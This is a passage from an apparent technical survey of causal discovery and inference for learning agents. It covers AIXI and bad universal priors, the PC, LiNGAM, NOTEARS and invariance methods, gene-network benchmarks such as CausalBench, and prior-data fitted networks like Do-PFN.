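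*Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (Dhir, Power and van der Wilk, 2024) applies this approach to much more flexible models. It gives cause and mechanism separate priors and compares how probable the data are under each causal direction. The method can choose the wrong direction, unlike methods that guarantee the right one under strict assumptions about the mechanism, but it allows more realistic assumptions.

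Data from several places can provide stronger evidence. Suppose we have records from two towns.

| | Town 1 | Town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How often X = 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| How often Y = 1 when X = 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| How often Y = 1 when X = 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| How often Y = 1 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| How often X = 1 when Y = 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| How often X = 1 when Y = 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

If $X$ causes $Y$, the towns differ only in how common $X$ is. If $Y$ causes $X$, the frequency of $Y$ and the probabilities of $X$ with and without $Y$ must all differ between towns, by exactly the amounts that keep the second and third rows constant. A learner that expects causes and mechanisms to vary independently will find this coincidence improbable. Each additional town that fits the pattern makes the coincidence less probable, so the learner can become nearly certain that $X$ causes $Y$. Guo, Tóth, Schölkopf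 and Huszár (2023) prove in *Causal de Finetti* that data from many such environments can identify causal structure if mechanisms vary independently and there are no hidden common causes.

Independent variation is still an assumption about causes. It would be false if hospitals with more severe patients also had better equipment, because a common factor would affect both how ill the patients are and how they respond to treatment. But it is very general, and a designer can build it into a system without knowing what any of the variables mean.

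### Simplicity as the prior

A preference for short descriptions is more general still, since it does not mention causes at all. Janzing and Schölkopf (2010), in *Causal Inference Using the Algorithmic Markov Condition*, connect simplicity to causal direction through *algorithmic independence*. They assume that a description of the cause's distribution does not help to shorten a description of the mechanism. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs something. If $X$ causes $Y$, the assumption implies, up to a constant, that

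$$K(P(X)) + K(P(Y \mid X)) \;\le\; K(P(Y)) + K(P(X \mid Y))$$

In Town 2, the causal description needs two numbers, a frequency of 0.2 for $X$ and an error rate of 0.1 for $Y$. The reverse description needs three (0.26, 9/13 and 1/37), so simplicity favours the true direction. In Town 1, each direction needs only two numbers, a frequency of 0.5 and an error rate of 0.1, so simplicity does not distinguish between them.

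No program can compute $K$ in general, so practical methods must approximate it. A simplicity prior can also favour the wrong model. In Emadi's trees of variables that copy each other, "every variable copies the first" is a short description, while specifying a typical tree of ten variables takes about 30 bits. The prior therefore gives the simpler tree much more weight, and passive data never correct this if the real tree is different. Such a prior works only if simple causal systems are common.

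The best-developed simplicity prior is due to Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in the 1960s as a general method for predicting sequences. It uses a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer $U$ that can run any program. Solomonoff's prior for a string of data $x$ adds up the weights of all programs whose output begins with $x$:

$$\lambda_U(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, so each extra bit halves the program's weight. To predict what comes next, the method discards the programs that have already made a wrong prediction and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights.

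What counts as short depends on the programming language. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, illustrate this with a box that contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the code first separates fruit from vegetables, the carrot gets a probability of 1/2 and each fruit gets 1/4. If each item has its own symbol, each gets a probability of 1/3.

The choice of language has only a limited effect on sequence prediction. A program written in one universal language can run in another with a translator of fixed length, so changing the language reduces any prior weight by at most a constant factor. The number of errors in predicting a deterministic computable sequence is at most a constant multiple of the length of its shortest program, and changing the language changes that length by at most a constant.

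This guarantee does not cover interventions. A learner that uses Solomonoff's prior on passive records predicts the next passive record. Two programs that print the same records are equally accurate, even if one computes $Y$ from $X$ and the other computes $X$ from $Y$. The method also cannot represent someone setting $X$ from outside.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns by acting, adds the missing input, which is the agent's actions. Its hypotheses are programs that read these actions one at a time and output what the agent perceives after each, including a reward. AIXI gives shorter programs more weight, discards or downweights those that predict badly, and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run it exactly, and Leike (2016) proves in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that even an unlimited series of improving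 approximations cannot converge to it.

AIXI has no causal graph, but its setup includes two causal assumptions. Each program that models the environment takes the agent's actions as outside inputs, and what the agent perceives cannot depend on actions it has not yet taken. These assumptions specify which variables the agent sets, but not what any action affects.

Even the first assumption is optional. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to an agent that predicts its own actions as well as its perceptions, so it treats its choices as evidence about the rest of the world. For example, if it plays a game against an exact copy of itself, its decision to cooperate makes it expect the copy to cooperate, although neither decision causes the other. An agent that treated its choice as an independent intervention would ignore that evidence.

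### Learning only about the actions taken

As AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of the reward that policy will earn is guaranteed to converge to the true value. But this guarantee covers only the actions AIXI takes. Its predictions about what would happen if it acted differently may stay wrong forever, and a planner needs those predictions to compare its options.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct priors that give every computable environment some weight, as a universal prior must, but make AIXI behave badly.

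Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* makes an agent with a fixed lifespan believe that its actions do not matter. Suppose the agent has two buttons and will live for $m$ steps. They design a universal machine on which every program starts with $m$ random bits, one for each step, and each bit determines whether the machine swaps the buttons at that step. Since every pattern of swaps has equal weight, the agent expects the same result from either button. Experience at one step does not help it predict whether the buttons will be swapped at the next, so every policy is optimal by the agent's own standards. The machine is very artificial, since it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and the construction fails if the agent lives longer than $m$ steps.

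Their *dogmatic prior* is harder to dismiss. Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal prior and any computable policy, such as doing nothing. They then add an environment that behaves just as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The new environment gets a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior gets $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number.

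While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the prior make identical predictions, so nothing it sees changes their relative weight. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the agent remains 99% sure that departing from the policy would be disastrous. It therefore values any departure at less than 0.01, and follows the policy as long as it expects a reward above 0.01 from doing so. In a task that rewards guessing bits correctly, this can keep AIXI following a policy that gets only a third of them right, when tossing a coin would get half.

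The dogmatic agent has the same problem as the passive learner that stayed at 0.7. In the earlier calculation, twenty experiments overcame a prior of 0.01. The dogmatic agent gives the ordinary prior about the same probability, but it never runs the first experiment because it expects it to go badly.

Requiring only that the universal machine be close to an ordinary one does not rule out bad priors like this. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, an ordinary machine's programs need at most seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine. Translating in the other direction takes more bits, because the translation has to describe the policy, but a simple policy adds few. Any such requirement also depends on which machine counts as ordinary. Leike and Hutter cite Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to single out natural machines by how easily they simulate each other, which failed because the probability distribution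 he was looking for does not exist.

A Bayesian agent can still succeed with a bad prior in some cases. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it maximizes only the next reward, because the threat of later punishment then doesn't affect its choices. A Bayesian agent also learns to act optimally in some restricted classes of environments where it can always return to any situation, provided it plans further and further ahead.

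Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own beliefs recommend. Leike and Hutter point to BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, whose average performance approaches the best possible whatever universal machine defines its prior. To achieve this, it has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, because the standard compares its performance only with the best it could do from its current situation.

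Leike later proved a similar guarantee for *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. With the dogmatic prior above, about one pick in a hundred would come from the ordinary part at first, so the agent would eventually try something other than the prescribed policy. It would then learn whether the punishment was real, but if it was, the agent could never recover. Leike's bound on the total reward lost through learning therefore assumes that the environment lets the agent recover from mistakes. Where mistakes can be permanent, the agent needs a good prediction of an action's consequences before it first tries that action.

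## Recovering causes from passive data with general assumptions

An agent that has not yet acted can sometimes predict the result of an action from records alone if it assumes something general about how causes work. Searching for causal graphs this way is called *causal discovery*. If the assumption is false, the method may return a wrong graph with no sign of the error.

### Testing for independence

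The PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published in 1991, uses the fact that different causal graphs can imply different independences between variables. It takes a table with a row for each case and a column for each variable. It assumes that causes never form a loop, that no two variables share a hidden common cause, and that the data are faithful, meaning that every independence comes from a missing arrow rather than from effects that cancel out.

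Take the cars from the earlier example, but let a charged battery and fuel in the tank make a start likely instead of certain, and add a fourth column for whether the driver reaches work on time. PC then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables, which makes six lines.
2. Delete the line between any two variables that are independent. Charge and fuel are, so five lines remain.
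3. Delete the line between any two variables that are independent once a third is known. If we know whether the car started, neither charge nor fuel gives further information about punctuality, so two more lines go.
4. Try again with two known variables at a time. Here this deletes nothing, and the remaining lines join "car starts" to each of the other three.
5. Look for colliders. Charge and fuel were independent before we knew whether the car started, so both arrows must point into "car starts".
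6. Add any arrows that now follow. If punctuality caused the car to start, "car starts" would be a collider between charge and punctuality, and step 3 would not have separated them. The last arrow therefore runs from starting to punctuality.

In this case PC recovers the whole graph. If the table had no column for fuel, there would be no collider, and PC would return charge, starting and punctuality joined in that order by two lines without arrowheads. That output represents an equivalence class of three graphs (two chains and a fork), and an agent could not tell from it whether charging batteries would help anyone get to work on time.

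Faithfulness does more than any other assumption to replace the missing graph, but it can fail badly. Suppose a house has a boiler that responds to the outdoor temperature. Each degree of cold outside would cool the rooms by half a degree, but the boiler adds just enough heat to offset this, apart from some random variation in its output. Outdoor and indoor temperature are then independent, even though outdoor temperature affects indoor temperature both directly and through the boiler. PC deletes the line between the two temperatures, keeps the line from each to the boiler, and finds a collider at the boiler. In the resulting graph, indoor temperature affects the boiler and the boiler affects nothing. An agent that relied on this graph would wrongly predict that switching off the boiler in January wouldn't cool the house.

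More data would not reveal the mistake, because a system with the graph PC returns could produce exactly the same records. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) describes faithfulness as untestable for this kind of reason. Exact cancellation is very unlikely if the strengths of effects are unrelated to each other, but heating controls and living bodies work by making effects cancel.

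The assumption of no hidden common causes is easier to give up. A later algorithm, FCI, allows for such causes and marks the arrows that a hidden common cause might explain. For the cars, FCI can no longer establish that charge affects starting, since careful owners might both charge their batteries and look after their engines. But it still establishes that starting affects punctuality. If a hidden factor influenced both starting and punctuality, charge and punctuality would be related among the cars that started, just as charge and fuel are related among the cars that failed to start. Charge and punctuality are unrelated among the cars that started, so under faithfulness no such factor exists. Passive data can therefore show the result of an action even when there may be hidden causes, but only if the records happen to include the right neighbouring variables.

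### Using the shape of the noise

With only two variables, independence tests cannot determine which causes the other, because "$X$ causes $Y$" and "$Y$ causes $X$" imply the same independences. In 2006, Shohei Shimizu and colleagues showed how to find the direction under stronger assumptions. Their method, LiNGAM, assumes that every variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise, that the noise does not follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and that there are no hidden common causes.

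Suppose $X$ is the roll of one die, and $Y$ is $X$ plus the roll of a second die. LiNGAM fits a line in each direction and checks whether the *residual*, the actual value minus the line's prediction, depends on the input. If we predict $Y$ from $X$, the residual is the second roll minus its average, which varies in the same way whatever $X$ is. If we predict $X$ from $Y$, the best guess is $Y/2$. When $Y$ is 12, $X$ must be 6 and the residual is 0, but when $Y$ is 7, $X$ could be anything from 1 to 6 and the residual ranges from −2.5 to 2.5. The residual is independent of the input only when we predict $Y$ from $X$, so LiNGAM returns $X \to Y$.

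The method needs a test that detects any kind of dependence, because the fitted line always leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with the input. With more than two variables, one version of LiNGAM looks for a variable that, when used to predict each of the others, leaves residuals independent of itself. It puts that variable first in the causal order, subtracts its influence from the rest, and repeats. The output is a single, fully directed graph with weighted arrows instead of an equivalence class.

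Linear systems with normal noise defeat LiNGAM. If we replace the two dice with normal variables of equal variance, their sum and their difference are independent, so the residual passes the test in both directions. Normal noise causes no such difficulty when the effect is curved. As Reisach and colleagues recount, Patrik Hoyer and others proved in 2009 that *additive-noise models*, in which $Y = f(X) + N$ for a nonlinear $f$ and independent noise $N$, are identifiable whatever the distribution of the noise. (The proof leaves out a few special combinations of function and noise.)

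We can partly test these assumptions with data, which is an advantage over faithfulness. If the residual depends on the input whichever variable we use as the input, the true system cannot be an additive-noise model, perhaps because a hidden factor drives both variables. But passing the test does not prove the assumption. Suppose a machine first picks $Y$ with the frequencies of a two-dice total, then picks $X$ from the first rolls that could have given that total, in the proportions in which they occur with it. The records have the same distribution as the dice records, so LiNGAM again returns $X \to Y$, but now changing $X$ would not affect $Y$.

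How often real data satisfy the assumptions about noise that make causal direction recoverable is an empirical question. The Tübingen cause–effect pairs are a standard collection of real two-variable datasets, such as altitude and temperature, whose causal direction is already known. *FoundCause* (2026) gives results on them for SLOPPY, HECI and RECI, three methods that compare regressions in the two directions. SLOPPY is right on 69.8% of pairs and HECI on 68.9% when the pairs are weighted so that near-duplicates don't dominate. With equal weights, both get 60.3% and RECI gets 58.8%, where chance would give 50%. The task is also easier than the one an agent faces, because every pair has a causal direction to find.

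### Continuous optimisation and the variance shortcut

Ten variables allow about four billion billion acyclic graphs, so a program cannot try them all. NOTEARS, which Xun Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns the search into the kind of smooth optimisation that trains neural networks. Let $\mathbf{X}$ be the data table, with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, and let the entry $W_{kj}$ of a matrix $W$ be the strength of the arrow from variable $k$ to variable $j$. Leaving out a penalty for having too many arrows, the basic version solves

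$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{n}\lVert \mathbf{X}-\mathbf{X}W\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{tr}\!\left(e^{W\circ W}\right)-d=0$$

The first part measures the error in predicting each variable from its supposed causes. In the second, $W\circ W$ is the matrix of squared strengths, and the trace is $d$ plus a positive amount for every loop of arrows, so it equals $d$ only if there are no loops. The program adjusts all the strengths at once, then drops the weakest arrows.

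On simulated data, NOTEARS recovered graphs close to the true ones, even when normal noise should have made the direction of many arrows impossible to determine. Reisach and colleagues traced this to the variances of the variables, which depend on the units of measurement. In a two-variable system, the error for an arrow from $A$ to $B$ is the variance of $A$ plus the variance of $B$ that remains once $A$ is known. Suppose $A$ causes $B$, $A$ has variance 1, and $B$ is $A$ plus noise of variance 1. The arrow from $A$ to $B$ gives an error of $1 + 1 = 2$, while the reverse arrow gives $2 + 0.5 = 2.5$. NOTEARS picks the arrow with the lower error, which here is the correct one. Recording $A$ in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000. The errors become 10,001 and 5,002, so NOTEARS picks the wrong arrow.

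With this measure of error, the method tends to treat the variable with the lower variance as the cause. That works in simulations because each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds its own noise, so variance tends to increase from cause to effect. Reisach and colleagues define *varsortability* as the share of directed paths from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. In their simulated linear systems, set up according to common practice, varsortability averages above 0.94.

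To show how much can be inferred from the variances alone, they wrote a deliberately simple program, *sortnregress*, that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each on those before it. It matched NOTEARS on the raw simulated data. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS failed to recover the graph or even its equivalence class, and *sortnregress* did no better than a random ordering. In a widely used set of real measurements of signalling proteins, varsortability was 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

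Some such clues survive rescaling. In a chain of three variables with equal noise and effects of strength 1, the variances are 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is 0.71 between the first two variables and 0.82 between the last two, and rescaling changes neither. A rule that points the arrows toward the stronger correlation would therefore beat chance on simulated chains, even though a chain and its reverse are observationally equivalent. The rule exploits how researchers draw random numbers for their simulations, and real chains need not follow the same pattern.

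Instead of a known graph, this approach assumes that the variables are measured in units that make their noise comparable. If the noise variances in a linear system are equal or known, the graph is identifiable, but we cannot tell from the data whether they are. Using the same unit for every variable does not guarantee equal noise variances. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player who stands at various distances from the board. The distance affects how far the dart lands from its target, but the misses may vary much less than the distances do, even when both are measured in centimetres.

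### Relations that hold in several environments

Data from several places or periods can supply causal information that a single dataset lacks, as in the example of the two towns. *Invariant causal prediction*, which Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen published in 2016, uses such data to look for the direct causes of one outcome at a time. It assumes that the outcome responds to its direct causes in the same way in every environment, whatever else changes.

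Suppose rainfall affects the harvest, and the harvest affects how many lorries leave the farms. In standard units, the harvest equals rainfall plus noise of variance 1, and lorry traffic equals the harvest plus noise of variance 1. Rainfall has variance 1 in the first region and 4 in the second. For each set of possible causes, the method checks whether the harvest depends on that set in the same way in both regions.

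| Supposed causes of the harvest | Best prediction, region 1 | Best prediction, region 2 | Same in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Average (error 2) | Average (error 5) | No |
| Rainfall | Rainfall (error 1) | Rainfall (error 1) | Yes |
| Lorries | 2/3 × lorries (error 2/3) | 5/6 × lorries (error 5/6) | No |
| Both | Half of each (error 1/2) | Half of each (error 1/2) | Yes |

Two sets pass. The method cautiously returns only the variables that belong to every passing set, so it returns rainfall. If the two regions had been identical, every set would have passed, including the empty one, and the method would have returned no causes. If soil quality had also changed how the harvest responds to rain, probably no set would have passed, and the user would have learned that the assumption was false. Invariance across recorded environments is therefore testable. Extending it to an agent's own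 intervention requires a further assumption, which is sound if the intervention doesn't change the mechanism that produces the outcome.

The method needs a list of meaningful variables, which a system that learns from images or raw text does not have. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) for such cases in 2019. It trains a network to convert the raw input $x$ into features $\Phi(x)$ on which a single predictor $w$ is optimal in every training environment at once. With $R^e$ as the average error in environment $e$, the goal is

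$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{v} R^e(v\circ\Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

This problem is too hard to solve directly, so in practice the training procedure adds a penalty that grows as $w$ gets further from the optimum in any environment. Arjovsky and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% at test time. The digit's shape predicted the label 75% of the time in all three settings. Ordinary training relied on colour and got about 17% right at test time, while IRM got about 67%.

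Researchers later found serious limits to IRM. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues proved in 2021 that, even in linear systems, IRM can fail unless there are more training environments than misleading features, because otherwise some combination of misleading features can keep a constant relation to the label in every training environment. For nonlinear systems, they showed that a network can nearly satisfy IRM's conditions in training and still behave like an ordinarily trained one on sufficiently different test data. In 2020, two of IRM's inventors, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, compared it and other methods on standard image collections and found that none clearly beat carefully tuned ordinary training.

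Using IRM for planning has another problem, which more environments of the same kind would not solve. In the harvest example, two sets of variables pass the test, and IRM selects the one with the lower error, which includes lorries. The resulting predictor works equally well in both regions. But if an agent used it to predict the effect of sending out ten extra lorries, it would predict a harvest five units larger. A third region where lorry traffic followed the harvest less closely would expose the mistake. Stable prediction across environments is evidence about causes only if the environments differ in ways that change the non-causal relationships.

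### When nobody has named the variables

A robot's camera records pixels, but individual pixels are not useful variables for causal reasoning. *Causal representation learning* tries to recover both the hidden variables behind such data and the causal links between them. Passive data help even less here than when the variables are known, because different sets of variables, as well as different causal links, can fit the same data.

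Suppose a camera films a lamp whose position $L$ and brightness $M$ vary independently, each with a standard normal distribution. The quantities $U = (L+M)/\sqrt{2}$ and $V = (L-M)/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent and standard normal, and they also determine the image. A learner that finds $U$ and $V$ can therefore reproduce every image and predict how often each appears. But pushing the lamp sideways without changing its brightness changes both $U$ and $V$.

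A learner also cannot tell from passive images alone whether any hidden variable affects another. If a dimmer setting $D$ affects brightness through $B = D + N$, the learner can treat $D$ and $N$ as unrelated hidden variables and let the function that generates the image add them. The graph then has no arrows, but the images are the same.

Interventions help because they usually disturb one real variable at a time. Suppose an intervention raises the variance of the lamp's position $L$ to 4 and leaves brightness $M$ alone. $L$ and $M$ are still independent, and only $L$ has changed, but $U$ and $V$ have both changed and now have a covariance of 1.5. A learner that looks for variables that change separately can therefore reject $U$ and $V$, even if it isn't told what the intervention targeted.

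Theorems from 2023 establish how many interventions are enough for a learner to recover hidden variables and their graph, up to the order and scale of the variables. Chandler Squires and colleagues showed that one perfect intervention on each hidden variable is sufficient, and in the worst case necessary, if the hidden variables affect each other linearly and the observations are a linear mixture of them. Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues showed that without the linear assumptions, two different perfect interventions on each variable are sufficient under some technical conditions.

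Some hidden causes can be recovered without interventions if they have a simple enough form. Sood and Shah consider patients whose type of diabetes affects both their insulin dose and their response to it, so the pooled records misleadingly link higher doses to higher blood sugar. If the records omit the type but the patients fall into separate clusters, a statistical method for unmixing populations can estimate how common each type is and how each responds. Averaging the responses over the types then gives the effect of a dose, as the adjustment formula did for the hospital. This works only under assumptions about how the clusters differ. Sood and Shah list testing those assumptions as an open problem, along with handling overlapping clusters and continuous hidden causes.

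Researchers have seldom been able to test these methods outside simulations, because the true hidden variables in real data are usually unknown. *The Causal Chambers* (2024) provides physical devices whose causal structure is known and whose parts a computer can set. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) tested several representative methods on one of them, an optical device, and all of them failed to recover the causes the experimenters had set. The experiment mainly tests the methods' assumptions about how hidden causes produce the sensor readings. Success would have been weak evidence that the methods work on other systems, but a method that fails in such a simple, tightly controlled setting will probably fail in harder ones.

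### Tests on gene networks

Biology offers a much larger test for methods that start with named variables. Laboratories can now use CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to suppress one gene in a cell and measure the activity of thousands of others. A method can infer its causal graph from data on undisturbed cells, and researchers can compare the graph's arrows with the measured effects of suppressing each gene.

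*CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from two such experiments on human cells. The first covers 162,751 cells from the K562 line and 622 suppressed genes. The second covers 162,733 cells from the RPE1 line and 383 suppressed genes. Only about 11,000 cells in each are undisturbed. A method must return a list of gene pairs in which the first gene supposedly affects the second.

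Nobody knows the true network, so the benchmark scores these lists in two ways. One compares them with databases of known interactions and computes an F1 score, which combines the share of listed pairs that are in the databases with the share of database pairs that the method found. A perfect score is 1. The other measures how far the second gene's activity in each listed pair shifts when the first gene is suppressed, using the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of activity with and without suppression. A larger average shift means the method found stronger effects.

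The table's results come from the journal version, *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2025). GES searches for the graph with the best statistical score, and GIES extends it to interventional data. GRNBoost uses decision trees to predict each gene's activity from the activity of the others, without any causal theory. Mean Difference ranks pairs of genes by how much the second gene's average activity changes when the first is suppressed.

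| Method | Uses suppressed cells? | F1, K562 | F1, RPE1 | Average shift, K562 | Average shift, RPE1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | No | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.154 | 0.166 |
| GES | No | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.160 | 0.148 |
| NOTEARS (linear) | No | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.163 | 0.164 |
| NOTEARS (neural network) | No | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| sortnregress | No | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.161 | 0.157 |
| GRNBoost | No | 0.175 | 0.069 | 0.132 | 0.123 |
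| GIES | Yes | 0.023 | 0.030 | 0.155 | 0.144 |
| Mean Difference (top 5,000 pairs) | Yes | 0.168 | 0.240 | 0.442 | 0.384 |

PC and GES scored far below GRNBoost on the databases, and below the program that Reisach and colleagues wrote to expose a flaw in simulations. The average shifts for all the passive methods were small and similar. GIES found no stronger effects than GES, although it used data from more than ten times as many cells and from interventions that should have settled the direction of the arrows. Chevalley and colleagues conclude that many of these methods extract very little information from the data.

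Some of this is due to the benchmark. The databases are incomplete and favour well-studied genes, so even an excellent method would score well below 1. PC, GES and GIES could not handle all the genes at once, so the researchers ran them on smaller groups and combined the results. Any common cause in another group was then hidden, which breaks one of PC's assumptions. But the biology breaks the assumptions too, because genes regulate each other in feedback loops, the records leave out some genes, and a cell's stage of development can affect many genes together.

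Mean Difference came out of a competition that Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues organised to encourage better use of the interventions (*The CausalBench challenge*, 2023). Its high scores are weaker evidence of causal discovery than they look, because the benchmark tests methods on new cells in which researchers suppressed the same genes. Mean Difference can therefore score well by reporting effects already in its training data. With only a quarter of the interventions, the average shift for its top 1,000 pairs fell from 0.590 to 0.458 on K562 and from 0.712 to 0.431 on RPE1. Predicting the effects of genes that nobody has suppressed is a different and harder task.

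In *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, Sprengel and Velten (2026) compared simulated and real data more directly. All but one of their methods used interventions. On simulated networks of 10 genes without measurement noise, DCDI, a neural-network relative of NOTEARS that uses interventions, scored 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that favours precision, compared with 0.80 for Mean Difference and 0.76 for GIES. Adding realistic measurement noise sharply reduced DCDI's accuracy but had little effect on Mean Difference.

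On real melanoma cells, Mean Difference tended to score highest, and most of the causal methods often scored close to random guessing. On the full set of 221 genes, no two predicted networks shared more than 4.8% of their combined arrows. Since the methods used the same cells, most of what they returned must have come from their assumptions or from noise.

Mean Difference's typical mistake is to draw a direct arrow wherever one gene affects another through a third. This matters to a biologist who wants to know the mechanism, but less to an agent that needs only to predict what suppressing the first gene will do, since that prediction includes indirect effects. Interventions can also support more detailed models at scale. Brown, Tokolyi and colleagues (2025), in *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on gene network structure*, used measured responses to infer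 a causal network among 788 genes.

Causal discovery methods have also performed poorly on business data. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) tested tuned methods on financial records that followed many variables over time. The methods recovered less of the known structure than simple correlations between pairs of variables when the researchers ranked possible effects separately for each action, and no more than the correlations when they ranked possible causes separately for each outcome.

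Jonnalagedda and colleagues also measured how far the records departed from what the methods require. Extreme values remained common even after the researchers capped the largest ones, and revenue drifted almost like a random walk, which can make unrelated series look connected. The company had taken 40 of the 71 actions too rarely for anyone to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. Users can run these checks before choosing a discovery method, but no such check can detect effects that cancel out, as they did in the house with the boiler.

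## Neural networks pretrained on simulated causal systems

Each causal discovery method relies on assumptions that its designers can state in a sentence, such as the absence of hidden common causes. A newer approach builds the assumptions into a simulator instead. Designers write a program that generates random causal systems, then train a neural network to use data collected without intervening on those systems to predict what interventions would do. The trained network can then predict the effect of an action from a table of real records, without being given a causal graph.

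These *prior-data fitted networks*, or PFNs, date from 2022. The best-known one, TabPFN, makes ordinary predictions, such as which patients will recover, from tables of data. A PFN is a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and takes a whole table as input much as a language model takes a prompt. Its weights stay the same when it processes a new table.

### Training on simulated interventions

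Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, extended the method from ordinary prediction to causal effects. Their training program repeats these steps for millions of simulated systems:

1. Draw a random structural causal model, with its own graph, equations and noise.
2. Run it undisturbed to produce a table of treatments, outcomes and other variables, known as *covariates*.
3. Generate new cases from the same system, record their covariates before treatment, set the treatment to 0 or 1 regardless of its usual causes, and compute the outcome.
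4. Give the network the passive table, plus the covariates and treatment of a new case, and have it output a probability distribution for the outcome.
5. Adjust the network's weights to raise the probability it gives to the simulated outcome.

The training loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_\theta(y \mid do(t), x, D)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the passive table, $x$ and $t$ are the new case's covariates and treatment, $y$ is its simulated outcome, and $q_\theta$ is the output of a network with weights $\theta$. The average is over everything the simulator generates.

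Minimising this loss makes the network approximate a Bayesian calculation. Suppose the outcome is yes or no, and that among all simulated cases with a particular $D$, $x$ and $t$, a share $r$ turn out yes. If the network gives "yes" a probability of $q$, its average loss on these cases is $-r\log q-(1-r)\log(1-q)$, which is lowest when $q=r$. The share $r$ is itself an average over every system $\psi$ that could have produced the table:

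$$r = \sum_\psi P(\psi \mid D, x)\;P(y=1 \mid do(t), x, \psi)$$

The weights $P(\psi \mid D, x)$ are the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give each system if the simulator were the prior. In practice, the same table almost never comes up twice, so the network has to generalise from similar tables and its answer is only approximate. Robertson and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. They note that the result concerns average performance over simulated systems, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer for any real system.

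Dont-PFN was trained on the same simulated systems as Do-PFN, but to predict outcomes when nobody intervenes. On test systems with six different graphs, Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions significantly better than Dont-PFN. Do-PFN therefore learned something from the simulated interventions that it could not have learned from the tables of passive observations alone.

### What each simulator includes

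The three main networks of this kind differ in the systems they trained on.

| Network | Systems in the simulator | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | Many graphs, some with hidden confounders | Distribution of the outcome after an intervention |
| CausalPFN | Only systems whose recorded covariates account for all confounding | Distribution of the average outcome under each treatment |
| CausalFM | One of three settings, which the user chooses | Distribution of the treatment's effect |

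Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) trained CausalPFN only on systems that satisfy *ignorability*, the assumption that no confounding remains once the covariates are known. If the hospital's table had no column for severity, an ideal network of this type would predict 58% recovery with the drug and 72% without it, because those would be the right answers in every system it had trained on.

*Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CausalFM. Its *back-door* setting makes the same assumption as CausalPFN. The other two settings allow a hidden confounder but require extra information.

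One of these uses an *instrument*, a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. Suppose a clinic picks patients at random and sends them letters recommending a pill. On average, patients who get a letter take two more pills and have one fewer headache per week than those who don't. If the effect is proportional to the dose, each pill prevents half a headache, even if hidden factors also influence who takes pills. In the *front-door* setting, the treatment affects the outcome only through a recorded intermediate variable that the hidden confounder does not directly affect.

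### Results on simulated outcomes

Ma and colleagues compared the three networks with conventional methods that need retraining on every dataset. The table gives the typical error in the predicted effect for each type of person (lower is better). The Jobs test uses real covariates from an employment study but simulated outcomes.

| Test | Best conventional method | CausalPFN | Do-PFN | CausalFM |
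|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-door, ten synthetic datasets | 0.563 | 0.557 | 0.586 | 0.515 |
| Back-door, Jobs | 0.652 | 0.528 | 0.482 | 0.478 |
| Yes-or-no instrument | 0.427 | not tested | 0.523 | 0.422 |
| Continuous instrument | 0.516 | not tested | 0.675 | 0.579 |
| Front-door | 0.889 | not tested | 1.274 | 0.847 |

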